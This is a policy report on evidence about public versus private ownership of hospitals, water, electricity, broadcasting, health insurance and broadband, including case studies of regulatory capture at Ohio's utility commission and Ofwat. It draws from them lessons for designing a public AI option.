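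How hospitals are paid affects what their staff record. VA staff recorded telephone calls to patients, which Medicare hardly pays for, and private hospitals recorded none. Private hospitals were far more likely to record a consultation as complex, which pays better. Some of that difference may reflect extra care, and some may reflect generous billing. Either way, a private hospital might behave more like the VA if it had a fixed yearly budget, and a public hospital might behave less like the VA if it depended on fees.

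Chan and colleagues tested indirectly how much records matter, using veterans who went only to private hospitals. Ambulances sometimes took these veterans to their usual hospital and sometimes to another. Going to the usual hospital made almost no difference to survival until about 2009, when a federal law pushed hospitals to adopt electronic records. After 2010, going to the usual hospital lowered the death rate by about 1.9 percentage points, a little under half of the VA's advantage. So private hospitals could apparently copy part of what made the VA better, though the evidence is weaker than for the main result.

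The estimate also describes only the roughly 18% of veterans whose hospital depended on which ambulance company picked them up. About 24% went to the VA even with the companies least inclined to take them there, and 58% went elsewhere even with the companies most inclined to choose the VA. Every patient in the main sample had used the VA in the previous year, and a hospital that already holds a patient's records has an advantage in an emergency that it would not have with a new patient.

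Public hospitals do not always do better than private ones, even in the United States. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Frakes, Gruber and Justicz of military mothers who moved between births and had one baby in a military hospital and another in a private one. Births in the private hospitals cost more but had fewer complications.

### Veterans who gained a private alternative

The ambulance study left out veterans who lived more than 20 miles from a VA hospital. The 2018 MISSION Act changed the options for many of them by letting veterans use private providers at the VA's expense if they live too far from a VA centre. For specialist care, that means a drive of more than 60 minutes.

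Wu, Kanter and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the MISSION Act on Quality and Outcomes*, used that limit to study planned heart procedures between October 2016 and September 2022. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after the law, which removes any lasting gap between veterans in remote places and those in cities. The outcome was the share of patients who died or went back into hospital with heart trouble within 30 days. The table shows changes in that share in percentage points.

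| Procedure | Change in travel time for distant veterans, relative to near ones | Change in bad outcomes, near | Change in bad outcomes, distant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblocking an artery, usually with a stent | 30.5 minutes less | −0.5 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Bypass surgery | 27.4 minutes less | −6.5 | +1.6 | +8.1 |
| Replacing a heart valve | 33.1 minutes less | | | Could be chance |

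Care became more convenient for distant veterans, but for two of the three procedures their results got worse relative to those of veterans living near the VA. The artery result is stronger evidence against private hospitals, because most of the gap comes from distant veterans doing worse than before. For bypass surgery, four-fifths of the gap comes from improvement among nearby veterans, which counts against private hospitals only if distant veterans would have improved as much without the law. The Covid-19 pandemic, which fell in the years after the law, may also have affected remote patients differently.

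Peter Groeneveld, a coauthor of the study, discussed its other weaknesses with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Some veterans living near the VA could get private care through other rules, and the law may have changed which patients the VA paid for. He doubts that either problem accounts for the result.

Groeneveld also doubts that many veterans, or the VA doctors who refer them, have the data to tell a good private hospital from a bad one, though they can see how long the drive is. The VA's payments for outside care rose from $7.9 billion in 2014 to $18.5 billion in 2021, and passed $36 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to the VA (2026). If people can judge convenience but not results, this growth is poor evidence of the quality of outside care.

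### Private water companies in Argentina

The best-known natural experiment in water supply favours private operators. In the 1990s, private companies took over the water service in about 30% of Argentina's municipalities. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared the change in child deaths there with the change in municipalities that kept their existing providers.

Child mortality fell by about 8% in the municipalities that privatised, relative to the others. In the poorest areas it fell by 26%.

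Politicians decided which services to privatise, so the municipalities were not assigned at random, and private companies might have been more attracted to towns that were already improving. Galiani and colleagues therefore looked at causes of death, because cleaner water should prevent deaths from infections and parasites but not, for example, from accidents. Privatisation was associated with fewer deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases and no change in deaths from causes unrelated to water. If the privatised towns had just been getting richer, or opening clinics faster, other deaths would probably have fallen too.

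The poor probably gained most because new pipes and better treatment made the most difference in districts that had neither. Richer districts already had piped water.

The study's implications for ownership are less clear. In Buenos Aires, the largest case, the state kept ownership of the pipes, and a private consortium ran them under a 30-year contract that set targets for extending the network. A public regulator supervised the consortium. The study is therefore partly a test of public regulation. The public companies in the comparison had little money to invest after a decade of economic crisis, and a well-funded public company might have done as well as a private one.

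Argentina's financial collapse in 2001 and 2002 led the government to freeze water charges, and in 2006 it cancelled the Buenos Aires contract and set up a state-owned company. The study's data end before the collapse, so they cover the years when private companies were expanding but not the freeze or the cancellation.

### Loans for farm electricity

Farms in the United States in the 1930s had the same problem as poor districts in Argentina, because few companies would pay to build the lines. President Roosevelt chose a different remedy. In 1935 he created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which made cheap loans to electricity cooperatives. By 1940 it had lent more than $277 million to as many as 600 cooperatives in 44 states, according to Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology.

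Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, say that the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years, and some other counts put the rise higher. To measure the effect of Rural Electrification Administration loans, they compared changes within each county through the 1930s as the money arrived. The loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent falls in total farm output and land values during the Depression, but did much less for the rest of the local economy.

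Assignment was further from random here than in the ambulance study. The REA cared a great deal about whether a cooperative could repay, so its money probably went to counties with better prospects. Following a county over time controls for permanent advantages such as good soil, but not for a recovery that had already begun when the loan arrived.

Kitchens and Fishback also found that the subsidy looked large at the start but cost taxpayers little in the end, because the cooperatives repaid nearly all the loans. In a hypothetical case, a cooperative borrows $1 million from the government for 25 years at 3%, when a private lender would charge 6% to cover the risk. It repays about $57,400 a year. A private lender would have lent only about $734,000 in return for those payments, so the cooperative has received a subsidy worth about $266,000. If it repays in full and the government could borrow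 at 3%, taxpayers lose nothing.

The REA's success is evidence for public lending more than for public ownership, since the government owned neither the lines nor the cooperatives. Investor-owned companies got no such loans, but they might have connected as many farms if they had been lent money on the same terms and required to serve everyone in the area.

### Italian public television after an election

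People broadly agree on what good hospital, water and electricity services are, but much less on what good news coverage is. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) studies Italian television around the 2001 election, when government passed from the centre-left to Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition. The governing coalition largely controlled the public broadcaster, so the election changed who was in charge of its news. Berlusconi also owned the main private network.

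After the election, news on public television moved to the right. No single viewer had chosen this shift, so Durante and Knight could use surveys to see how people reacted to it. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch the public channels, which were still to the left of the private ones. Many left-wing viewers switched from the main public channel to another public channel that the left had controlled before and after the election.

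Both movements exposed viewers to news further to the left than they would otherwise have seen. This only partly offset the public channels' shift to the right, because some viewers did not notice the change, did not mind it, or liked the rest of the programme enough to stay.

This experiment is small, covering one election and one broadcaster. News programmes everywhere give more time to whoever is in government, so coverage would shift somewhat towards the winning side even without political pressure. The usual remedy would be to compare public television with private channels over the same months, but Italy's main private channels belonged to the new prime minister, which makes them a poor baseline.

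Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) point out that Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national channels for ten years between 1994 and 2011. He owned three of them and, as prime minister, had influence over the public ones. Executives he had appointed still worked at the public channels even when he was out of office.

Barone and colleagues studied Italy's later switch from analogue to digital television, which regions made on different dates between 2008 and 2012. The switch increased the number of free channels about tenfold. In regions that had switched, the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition fell by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Some viewers may have found better news, while others may have turned to entertainment and stopped watching news, but both groups saw less of the channels he controlled. Adding channels reduced his coalition's vote share, which a change of owner might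 not have done.

Political influence could also work by leaving things out. *Panem et circenses* uses transcripts of more than 20,000 hours of television news to study Italy's 2011 financial crisis, and finds that coverage moved away from politics while Berlusconi was prime minister.

### Sinclair's purchase of American stations

Private owners change the news too. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) studied a group of American local television stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large private company, bought in 2017. They used a computer model to sort more than 7.4 million transcript segments from 743 stations by topic, then compared the stations Sinclair bought with other stations in the same cities, before and after the purchase.

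The same-city comparison matters because local news might have been changing to suit its audience. Stations in a city compete for the same viewers, so if those viewers had wanted more national politics, Sinclair's rivals should have covered more of it too.

Sinclair's newly acquired stations gave about three percentage points more of their airtime to national politics than their rivals did, and their coverage moved sharply to the right. Martin and McCrain estimate in a summary of the work, *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news*, that coverage of local politics fell by roughly 10%. The stations lost only a very small share of their viewers.

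A company with many stations can make one national segment and show it on all of them, which costs much less than sending reporters to each city council. The change therefore saved money as well as suiting the owner's politics, and the study cannot fully separate the two motives. The study also covers only one company over a few months. Some station groups have not cut local coverage after buying a station, so the result is better evidence about Sinclair than about private owners in general.

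Sinclair's purchase was legal, and the stations were privately owned both before and after it. American rules at the time limited how much of the national audience one company's stations could reach, but they did not require a minimum amount of local news. A regulator could have set one, though a rule against political slant would have been much harder to write. In Italy, by contrast, the government could change the public broadcaster's news without a rule, because it already had the power to choose who ran the broadcaster.

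### Why the results differ, and where AI fits

In Argentina and on American farms, the gain came from reaching people who had no decent service. Money and an obligation to build mattered more than who the owner was, so a private company could succeed in Argentina and customer cooperatives in the United States. Most people with an internet connection can already use a capable chatbot for free, so a public chatbot for the general population would mostly replace a service they already have, as a VA hospital replaces a private one.

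AI still serves some people badly, including speakers of languages with little written text and researchers who cannot afford computing power. The REA and the Buenos Aires contract are useful precedents for helping them, and both suggest tying public money to a duty to serve. The REA's long loans would suit AI chips badly, because the chips go out of date quickly.

The results also differ according to whether users can judge quality. Dirty water shows up in laboratory tests and death statistics, so a regulator could hold Argentina's private water companies to account even if their customers couldn't. Unconscious patients cannot compare hospitals, and veterans planning heart surgery could not compare them much better. Most of Sinclair's viewers kept watching. With AI, the ease of judging quality varies by task, since users can check code far more easily than medical advice.

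An outside tester can put the same thousand medical questions to every AI model in an afternoon, whereas comparing hospitals requires waiting for patient outcomes. This makes it easier to regulate private models for accuracy than to regulate private hospitals, and easier to check a public model against its rivals.

How a provider earns money may matter as much as who owns it. Unlike VA hospitals, private hospitals earned more when they provided more care. Companies that charge business customers for each token a model produces have a similar incentive to favor long answers and extra steps, while a flat subscription rewards short answers. A government could change these incentives through its own purchasing contracts, without owning the companies.

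The power to appoint managers did the most damage where the service itself had political value. The president also appoints the head of the VA, but no party gains votes by changing how it treats heart attacks. Parties can gain from controlling the news, as happened at Italy's broadcaster and later, more severely, at public broadcasters in Poland and Hungary. A chatbot that answers questions about elections, wars and taxes is more like a news channel than a hospital, while a public data centre is more like a water company, although politicians could still influence who gets time on it. On this evidence, public ownership carries less risk of capture for computing infrastructure than for AI models.

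A private owner of an AI model can shift its content and lose few customers, as Sinclair did. Italian viewers could protect themselves only because they could easily switch channels, and many did not. Having several independent models, at least one of them outside the control of both the government and the largest companies, would give AI users the same limited protection.

No natural experiment yet compares public and private AI, because publicly owned models are too new and too few people use them. Governments could create such an experiment cheaply. Public computing centres usually have more applicants than they can serve, and many of the applications are about equally good. If a centre chose among those applications by lottery, researchers could later compare the winners with the losers, who would have had to rent private computing or do without.

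## Trials of public options in health care and broadband

Governments have long offered public options in other services, though a public AI option would be new. The term owes much to *The Public Option*, a 2019 book by the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott. Their *Reviving Public Action* describes a public option as a universal, affordable public service offered alongside private ones. The government sets or limits the price, and people can choose whether to use the service. Speaking to Vanderbilt University (2019), Sitaraman gave examples including public schools and public swimming pools.

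An interviewer for The American Prospect also concluded from the book that governments often do better by providing a service themselves than by regulating complicated private companies, which may capture the regulator. The best-known recent trials cannot show whether this is true, because private insurers run the plans.

### Washington's Cascade Select

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where Americans without insurance from an employer or a government programme can buy it, usually with a federal subsidy. Congress considered adding a government-run plan to these marketplaces but decided against it. Washington, Colorado and Nevada have since introduced what they call public options. In all three states private insurers sell the plans and bear the financial risk, while the state presses them to keep prices down. The plans are therefore a test of public regulation more than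 of public ownership.

Washington State's public option, Cascade Select, began in 2021. State law capped the plans' overall payments to hospitals and doctors at 160% of Medicare rates. The average commercial price in the state was about 174% of Medicare rates, according to *Options for states to constrain pricing power of health care providers*, so the cap lowered payments by about 8%. If 80% of a premium pays for care, the premium could fall by only about 6%.

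Hospitals could refuse to join Cascade Select, Washington State's public option, and an insurer cannot sell a useful plan in a county where no hospital will sign a contract. Only 1% of marketplace customers chose Cascade Select in its first year. Legislators then required hospitals that treat Medicaid patients or state employees to contract with a public option plan in counties that had no such plan. By 2025 the plans had 94,000 customers, 30% of the marketplace, according to KFF Health News' *Nevada Debuts Public Option Amid Tumultuous Federal Changes to Health Care*.

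The hospital rule was not the only change. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Enrollment triples in Washington’s Cascade Select Public Option* credited a rise in sign-ups from 8,000 to 27,000 in one year to competitive bidding among insurers, the payment limits and a new state subsidy. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The effect on prices is even less certain. Cascade Select had the lowest premium for silver plans, the middle tier of cover, in 31 of Washington's 39 counties in 2024 and in 26 in 2025. But some plan is always the cheapest, so this does not show that Cascade Select led rivals to charge less. The agency warned in *Cascade Select (Public Option)* (2023) that the plan's payment limits might be too high to reduce premiums much.

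More generous federal subsidies expired at the end of 2025, and the number of people with marketplace insurance in Washington fell by nearly 13%, to 249,977, according to state marketplace figures on ACA Signups. Enrollment in Cascade Select, the state's public option, still grew (Charlé, 2026, *WA's public option grows as overall healthcare enrollment shrinks*), perhaps because people who lost subsidies looked for the cheapest plan.

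### The Colorado Option

Since 2023, Colorado has required every insurer that sells to individuals or small employers to offer Colorado Option plans, with state-designed benefits, wherever it does business. The law also set premium targets of 5% below the insurer's 2021 price in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third, after adjusting for medical inflation. From 2026, premiums may rise no faster than medical inflation.

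The adjustment makes the targets milder than they sound. If an insurer charged $400 a month in 2021 and medical inflation ran at 4% a year, the adjusted price for 2025 would be $468. Taking off 15% gives $398, about the same as in 2021.

An insurer that misses its target can blame particular hospitals. The state's insurance commissioner may then hold a public hearing and order those hospitals to accept lower payments, but not below 155% of Medicare's rates. Pohl, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Colorado Option*, report that every case so far has been settled before the hearing, which they take as a sign that the threat works. Because of these settlements, the public has never heard the evidence, and a consumer advocate told the researchers it was hard to see what the process had achieved.

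The share of marketplace customers choosing Colorado Option plans rose from 13% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 50%, or 138,548 people, in 2026, according to Connect for Health Colorado's *Plan Year 2026 Open Enrollment Report* (2026). Only about 850 people had one of these plans through a small employer in 2025, in a market that covered about 175,000 people the year before. Many employers had never heard of the plans, and officials and small-business representatives told Pohl and colleagues that some insurers restricted brokers from offering them. The state banned the practice.

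Researchers disagree about whether the Colorado Option lowered premiums. Murray and Whaley, in *Estimating the Individual Market Premium Impacts of the Colorado Option*, compared Colorado with seven similar states. Shermeyer (2025), in *Affordability trade-offs following a public option*, used the same seven states and got nearly the opposite result. Pohl and colleagues instead compared people within Colorado.

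| Study | Comparison | Monthly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and Whaley | The two cheapest silver plans in Colorado and seven other states, 2020–2024 | $101 lower in Colorado than expected |
| Shermeyer | The second-cheapest silver plan in the same states, 2020–2025 | Rose by $68 more in Colorado |
| Pohl and colleagues | Coloradans who chose an option plan and similar people who never did, 2019–2025 | $14 to $33 lower for those who chose one |

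The results may depend heavily on one bankrupt insurer, Friday Health Plans, which stopped operating in Colorado in 2023 and had never sold insurance in any of the seven comparison states. Murray and Whaley adjusted for the number of insurers, so their estimate leaves out any price rise that followed Friday's exit. Shermeyer did not, and warns that his results do not show causation. Friday also collapsed in states with no public option, which makes it hard to blame Colorado's law for its failure. Murray and Whaley's estimate is probably the better guide to the direction of the effect, but it ranges from $12 to $191.

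Pohl and colleagues' smaller figure has a different weakness. If insurers made up for cheap option plans by charging more for their other plans, the gap between the two groups would widen and look like a saving. Pohl and colleagues' evidence on treatment bills is more useful. People with Colorado Option plans paid about $220 (15%) less a year out of pocket, probably because the plans cover family doctor and mental health visits for free.

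Most insurers missed the premium targets, according to Shermeyer, and many told the regulator the targets would force them to sell at a loss. Payments to hospitals may have fallen a little. In *Assessing Individual Market Hospital Outpatient Prices*, Murray and Whaley (2025) found prices for four common procedures 10% to 13% lower, including in rival plans, but all their estimates are also consistent with no change. Pohl and colleagues found that the median daily rate for a hospital stay fell from $4,365 to $4,304 where the state had started the hearing process, and rose from $3,514 to $3,563 elsewhere. They acknowledge that differences this small could be noise.

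Shermeyer's figures also show how a subsidy can hide a price rise. The federal subsidy equals the price of the second-cheapest silver plan minus what the government expects the customer to pay, and the customer can spend it on any plan. A 50-year-old Coloradan expected to pay $300 a month would have paid about $174 a month for the cheapest plan in 2020 and $95 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Without the subsidy, she would have paid $449 in 2020 and $665 in 2025.

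When the extra federal help ended, Colorado spent about $10.7 million a month of its own money to partly offset the loss, and marketplace sign-ups fell by only 2%. However, the duty to offer a public option applies only to insurers that stay in the market, and nothing obliges them to stay. Cigna is leaving the individual market nationwide, so more than 40,000 Coloradans will need a new insurer for 2027, as Ingold reported in *More than 40,000 Coloradans will need a new health insurance carrier* (2026).

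### Nevada's first year

Nevada's Battle Born State Plans went on sale for 2026. State officials expected about 35,000 customers and got 10,762, or roughly 10% of the marketplace. Among people who actively picked a plan, about 20% chose one of the new plans, according to Becker's *1 in 5 Nevadans using state marketplace enroll in new public option*. Many other marketplace customers presumably let their old plans renew, and a new service is unlikely to attract people who aren't comparing options.

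Three of the state's eight marketplace insurers offered the plans. The state's target was a premium 15% below a benchmark plan within four years, and the insurers planned to meet it partly by paying brokers less. Brokers, who help many people choose a plan, objected, and the state then promised them a flat fee.

The plans were unlikely to help many uninsured people. Nevada forecast in its federal application that only 600 more people would be insured in 2026 and 2,000 more by 2030, according to The Nevadan (2025). Nearly all of the 35,000 expected customers would have had insurance anyway. KFF estimated that recent federal changes could cause 100,000 Nevadans to lose coverage.

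### A public insurer in Los Angeles

L.A. Care is much closer to public ownership. A local public agency has run it since 1997, mainly for people on low incomes, and it joined California's marketplace in 2014 to compete with private insurers. For four years it had about 25,000 marketplace customers. In 2018 it became the cheapest plan in Los Angeles, and its marketplace membership rose to 74,000, then to 115,000 by 2022.

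Teotia, Arnold and Scheffler (2023), in *Association Between a Capitated, Low-cost, County-Based Public Health Insurance Option*, compared private insurers' premiums in Los Angeles with premiums in the 17 other regions of California. After 2018, premiums in Los Angeles grew 4.8 percentage points a year less than they expected. They estimated that this saved $345 million over four years, about 70% of which went to the federal government because lower premiums meant smaller subsidies.

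The result fits the theory that a public rival lowers prices only when it is good and cheap enough to take customers, but the headline estimate is less reliable than it appears. As a check, Teotia and colleagues repeated the analysis using false, earlier dates for when L.A. Care became the cheapest plan. They still found reductions of 4.4 and 3.6 points, not far below the real estimate. Neither was statistically significant, though the first came very close. Something else may already have been slowing premium growth in Los Angeles.

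No state law forced hospitals to join L.A. Care. Unlike a new public insurer, it already had contracts with doctors and hospitals from its work for low-income patients, and millions of members, which gave it bargaining power.

### Why most of the insurance cooperatives failed

Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government also lent about $2.4 billion to 23 new non-profit insurers, called CO-OPs, which would compete with existing insurers and be governed by their members. By 2021 only three were still selling insurance.

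The cooperatives had to set prices without any record of what their customers' care cost. Many charged too little and attracted people who needed a lot of care. CoOportunity Health, in Iowa and Nebraska, signed up about 120,000 people, several times as many as planned, and regulators closed it in early 2015. The law barred cooperatives from spending their federal loans on marketing, and Congress cut the loan programme's budget before any cooperative opened.

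The Affordable Care Act was supposed to compensate insurers whose costs were much higher than expected, using money from insurers whose costs were lower. For 2014, insurers were owed about $2.9 billion, but the government paid only 12.6% of it because Congress had forbidden officials to make up the shortfall from other funds. Large companies could absorb the loss, but a two-year-old cooperative often couldn't. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by Maine's cooperative that the government owed the money, but most of the other cooperatives had closed by then.

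The electricity cooperatives of the 1930s, by contrast, repaid nearly all of their federal loans. They served farms that no company wanted as customers, while the insurance cooperatives had to compete with many established insurers. Lending to new providers seems to work far better when they have no competitors.

### Medicare and its private rivals

Medicare began with a public plan, and Congress later let people choose a private one instead, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The government pays these private plans, now called Medicare Advantage, a fixed amount per member. More than half of the people eligible for a private plan are now enrolled in one.

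The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates that in 2026 the government will pay private plans 14% more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Although the plans were supposed to save money, the extra spending comes to about $76 billion, or more than $2,000 for each of roughly 35 million members. MedPAC's estimate for 2025 was 20%, or $84 billion. The gap narrowed partly because officials changed the formula that pays insurers more for sicker members.

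MedPAC gives two main reasons for the gap. People who join private plans tend to cost less than would be predicted from their medical records, and private insurers record more diagnoses, which makes their members look sicker. Insurers dispute MedPAC's method. They use part of the extra money for dental care, lower premiums and a yearly limit on patients' costs, which traditional Medicare does not offer. The growth of private plans is weak evidence that they are more efficient, because the government pays more for their members than it would in traditional Medicare.

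Traditional Medicare is useful even to people who never join it, because its prices give regulators a public yardstick. Washington's payment cap and Colorado's payment floor are both percentages of Medicare's prices. Without a public provider to consult, a regulator would have to work out a fair price from the hospitals' own accounts.

### California's insulin

In 2020 California passed a law to sell cheap generic medicines under its own label, CalRx. The state does not own a factory. In 2023 it gave $50 million to Civica, a non-profit company, to develop insulin. The first insulin, which the Indian company Biocon makes, went on sale in January 2026. It costs $11 a pen, or $55 for a pack of five.

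Sanofi had already cut the price of five pens of Lantus, the best-known equivalent, from more than $400 to under $100 at the start of 2024. The other two large manufacturers made similar cuts. California's plan may have added to the pressure, but a change in federal rules had a more obvious effect. From January 2024, companies that kept their high prices would have owed Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, more in rebates than the insulin sold for. The cuts applied across the country, so there are no unaffected states to compare with California.

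CalRx still sells for less than the reduced price of Lantus, and it gives California a supplier if the manufacturers raise their prices again. A similar delay would be worse for a public AI model, though. Insulin glargine, the drug in these pens, has been on sale since 2000 and is still in use, while an AI model that took three years to reach the public would be obsolete by the time it was released.

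### Chattanooga's internet service

Chattanooga, Tennessee, owns its electricity company, EPB, which in 2010 began offering one-gigabit-per-second internet service to every home and business in its area, years before most American cities had it. EPB paid for the fibre network with bonds and a federal grant of about $111 million, and uses the same cables to find and isolate faults in the power lines. The gigabit service cost about $350 a month at first and $70 by late 2013.

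Comcast, the main cable company, sued unsuccessfully to stop the network. In 2015 it offered a two-gigabit service in the city, but it did so in other places too, so competition from EPB cannot be the whole explanation. Bento Lobo, an economist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, estimated the network's benefits over its first ten years at about $2.7 billion. His figure depends on estimates of how many jobs would not otherwise have come to the city, which are hard to check.

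In 2018, David Talbot and colleagues at Harvard compared the price of basic broadband in 27 places where a community-owned network competed with a private one. The community network was cheaper over four years in 23 of them. The sample covers only networks that survived. Provo, Utah, by contrast, spent about $39 million on its own network and sold it to Google in 2013 for one dollar. Utah law had discouraged cities from selling internet service directly to households, so Provo had to rely on private companies to find customers.

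About 16 states restrict municipal broadband networks. Tennessee lets a city electricity company sell internet service only where it also sells electricity, so EPB could not connect neighbouring communities that asked for it. The Federal Communications Commission overrode the Tennessee law in 2015, but a federal appeals court restored it the following year. Private companies lobbied for many of the state restrictions, which is cheaper for them than matching a public rival's prices.

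### Design lessons for a public AI option

A public AI option would need suppliers, as Cascade Select needed hospitals. Most governments would have to rent computing power from the large cloud companies, which sell their own AI services. A government can avoid depending on these competitors by owning enough data centres, much as the veterans' health system employs its own doctors. Otherwise, it needs a legal requirement that cloud companies serve the public option on fair terms. The requirement must be in place before launch, since Washington lost two years by imposing one on hospitals later.

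A public option's subsidy matters as much as its supply. A Jotwell reviewer of Sitaraman and Alstott's book points out that the service will be unaffordable if the subsidy is too small, and that private competitors will be driven out if it is too large. When public and private providers are paid the same amount per user, private companies can gain by attracting customers who cost less to serve, as Medicare shows. In AI, a private company could take the users with short, simple questions and leave the public service with long documents and rare languages. Payments would have to reflect the cost of each kind of use. The cooperatives' experience is also a reason to commit the money several years ahead, in a form that the next legislature can't easily withhold.

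Rivals can also keep customers from seeing the public service. Brokers and other advisers helped about two-thirds of Colorado's customers enrol, so insurers that restricted brokers could seriously hurt the public option among small employers. For AI, the equivalents of brokers are app stores, the assistant that comes with a phone and the office software that employers already pay for. Colorado now requires its marketplace to label the public plans clearly, and a government could ask app stores and phone makers to do the same.

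A public option that is available to everyone may not benefit everyone. Sitaraman and Alstott (2021) concede in *Challenges in Designing Equitable Public Options* that poor, less educated and rural people, and people of colour, often lose out. A free commercial chatbot may also serve these groups worst, so a public AI service would need to fund staff in libraries, clinics and job centres to help them use it.

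## Case histories of captured regulators and captured public bodies

A public AI service would rely on regulators, ministers and legislators to keep its suppliers fair and protect its budget, and any of them could end up serving someone other than the public. Unlike most statistical studies, trials, inquiries and leaked recordings can show how this happens, because they reveal who paid, appointed or dismissed whom.

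The cases here became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common capture is. Every US state has a commission that regulates electricity companies, and Ohio's appears here because federal agents uncovered a bribe. Most of the others may be honest, but some may have been captured without anyone noticing. Places with independent prosecutors and a free press expose more scandals, so a country with many known cases is not necessarily worse governed than one with few.

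### FirstEnergy and Ohio's utility commission

FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, Ohio, had a subsidiary with two nuclear power stations that were losing money. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2018 after years of asking for government help.

FirstEnergy and its subsidiary also passed about $60 million to a political group that Larry Householder, a Republican state representative, secretly controlled. Householder spent it on electing allies, who made him Speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. That July the state enacted House Bill 6, which gave the nuclear plants about $1 billion from a new charge on electricity bills. The law also let FirstEnergy's local utilities lock in their unusually high revenue from 2018. When opponents tried to force a referendum on the law, Householder's group paid for a campaign against their petition, and the petition failed.

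In January 2019 FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to chair the company's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Randazzo helped to draft House Bill 6, according to prosecutors. In November 2019 his commission also cancelled a price review scheduled for 2024, which FirstEnergy executives had feared would cut the company's income.

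The five members of Ohio's commission serve staggered five-year terms, a nominating council draws up the shortlists, and the commission hears price cases in public. Those rules guard against a governor who wants to replace everyone at once, but they did nothing about a payment that Randazzo received before his appointment and kept secret.

FirstEnergy and its subsidiary spent about $64 million to obtain more than $1 billion, while a typical household would have paid about $10 a year. Stigler thought this kind of imbalance would let industries acquire the rules they want.

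Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020, and FirstEnergy later admitted the bribery and paid a $230 million penalty. Householder was serving a 20-year prison sentence in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). Randazzo died by suicide while facing state and federal charges.

Jurors in the state's case against the company's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, deliberated for nine days in March 2026 without agreeing on a verdict. One dispute at the trial was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. The former lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to get the job. Ohio's attorney general announced 22 new charges against the two men in June.

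A judge blocked the law's nuclear charge days before it was due to begin in 2021, and the legislature repealed the charge that spring. But the law's subsidy for two old coal plants lasted until 2025. In November 2025, more than six years after the law passed, the commission ordered FirstEnergy's Ohio companies to pay about $250 million in refunds and penalties.

### Thames Water and Ofwat

England's water companies are local monopolies that the government privatised, free of debt, in 1989. Ofwat, the economic regulator, sets limits on their prices every five years, and the Environment Agency polices their pollution.

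Ofwat based its prices on an imaginary company with a moderate amount of debt and mostly let real companies finance themselves as they liked. Suppose the imaginary company borrows 60% of its money at 4% and pays shareholders 8% on the rest, so Ofwat allows an average return of 5.6%. A real company that borrows 80% at the same rate pays lenders 3.2 of those 5.6 points. The other 2.4 go to shareholders, who supplied only a fifth of the money and so earn 12%. If lenders later charge 7%, interest takes the whole 5.6 points and these shareholders earn nothing, while shareholders in a company with 60% debt would still earn 3.5%.

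Thames Water serves 16 million people in and around London. An investor group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017. During that time, its debt rose from about £3 billion to more than £10 billion and its owners collected large dividends. The debt later approached £20 billion. MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025) reports that newer shareholders promised £750 million in July 2023, then refused to pay more in March 2024, calling the company "uninvestable" under the regulator's conditions.

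Critics who say that the industry captured Ofwat point to the jobs its staff later took. Cathryn Ross, Ofwat's chief executive until 2017, became a senior executive at Thames Water and briefly its joint interim head. Such moves may have given the industry influence, but investors walking away because they found Ofwat too strict does not suggest capture. Weakness and the wrong priorities explain more of Ofwat's failures. Ofwat and successive governments tolerated ageing pipes to keep bills low, which voters also wanted. Until a 2021 law, Ofwat also could not change a company's licence to restrict dividends without the company's consent or an appeal to the competition authority. In May 2025 it fined Thames £122.7 million, including £18.2 million for improper dividends, long after most of the money had gone.

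Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, led a review of the water industry that was published in July 2025. He recommended merging Ofwat with the bodies that oversee drinking water and water pollution. The new regulator would assign supervisors to get to know each company, as bank regulators do, whereas Ofwat had relied heavily on comparing companies' figures. On the day the review came out, the government agreed to abolish Ofwat. It had told Cunliffe not to consider nationalisation, so his report isn't evidence that private ownership with better regulation works better than public ownership.

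Ofwat was still deciding Thames Water's future in December 2026. In September the EFRA Committee of MPs had urged ministers, in *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), to turn down the company's creditors, who wanted relief from fines in return for investing. The committee preferred special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator runs the company and keeps the water flowing until it finds new owners.

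The creditors then improved their offer. In October 2025 they had proposed to write off about 25% of what Thames owed them. By December 2026 they were offering to write off about 40% of the company's main secured debt, or £6.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). They would also put in £3.5 billion of new equity and give the government a golden share. The company's board recommended the non-binding plan, according to Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026). Wraight's *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors* (2026) reports that lenders agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing in January.

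The possibility of special administration probably gave the government a stronger bargaining position, because the creditors would lose much of their money if a court ordered it. A regulator of a failing AI company that hospitals and banks depended on would need a similar power. Without it, the regulator could only accept the owners' terms or let the service stop.

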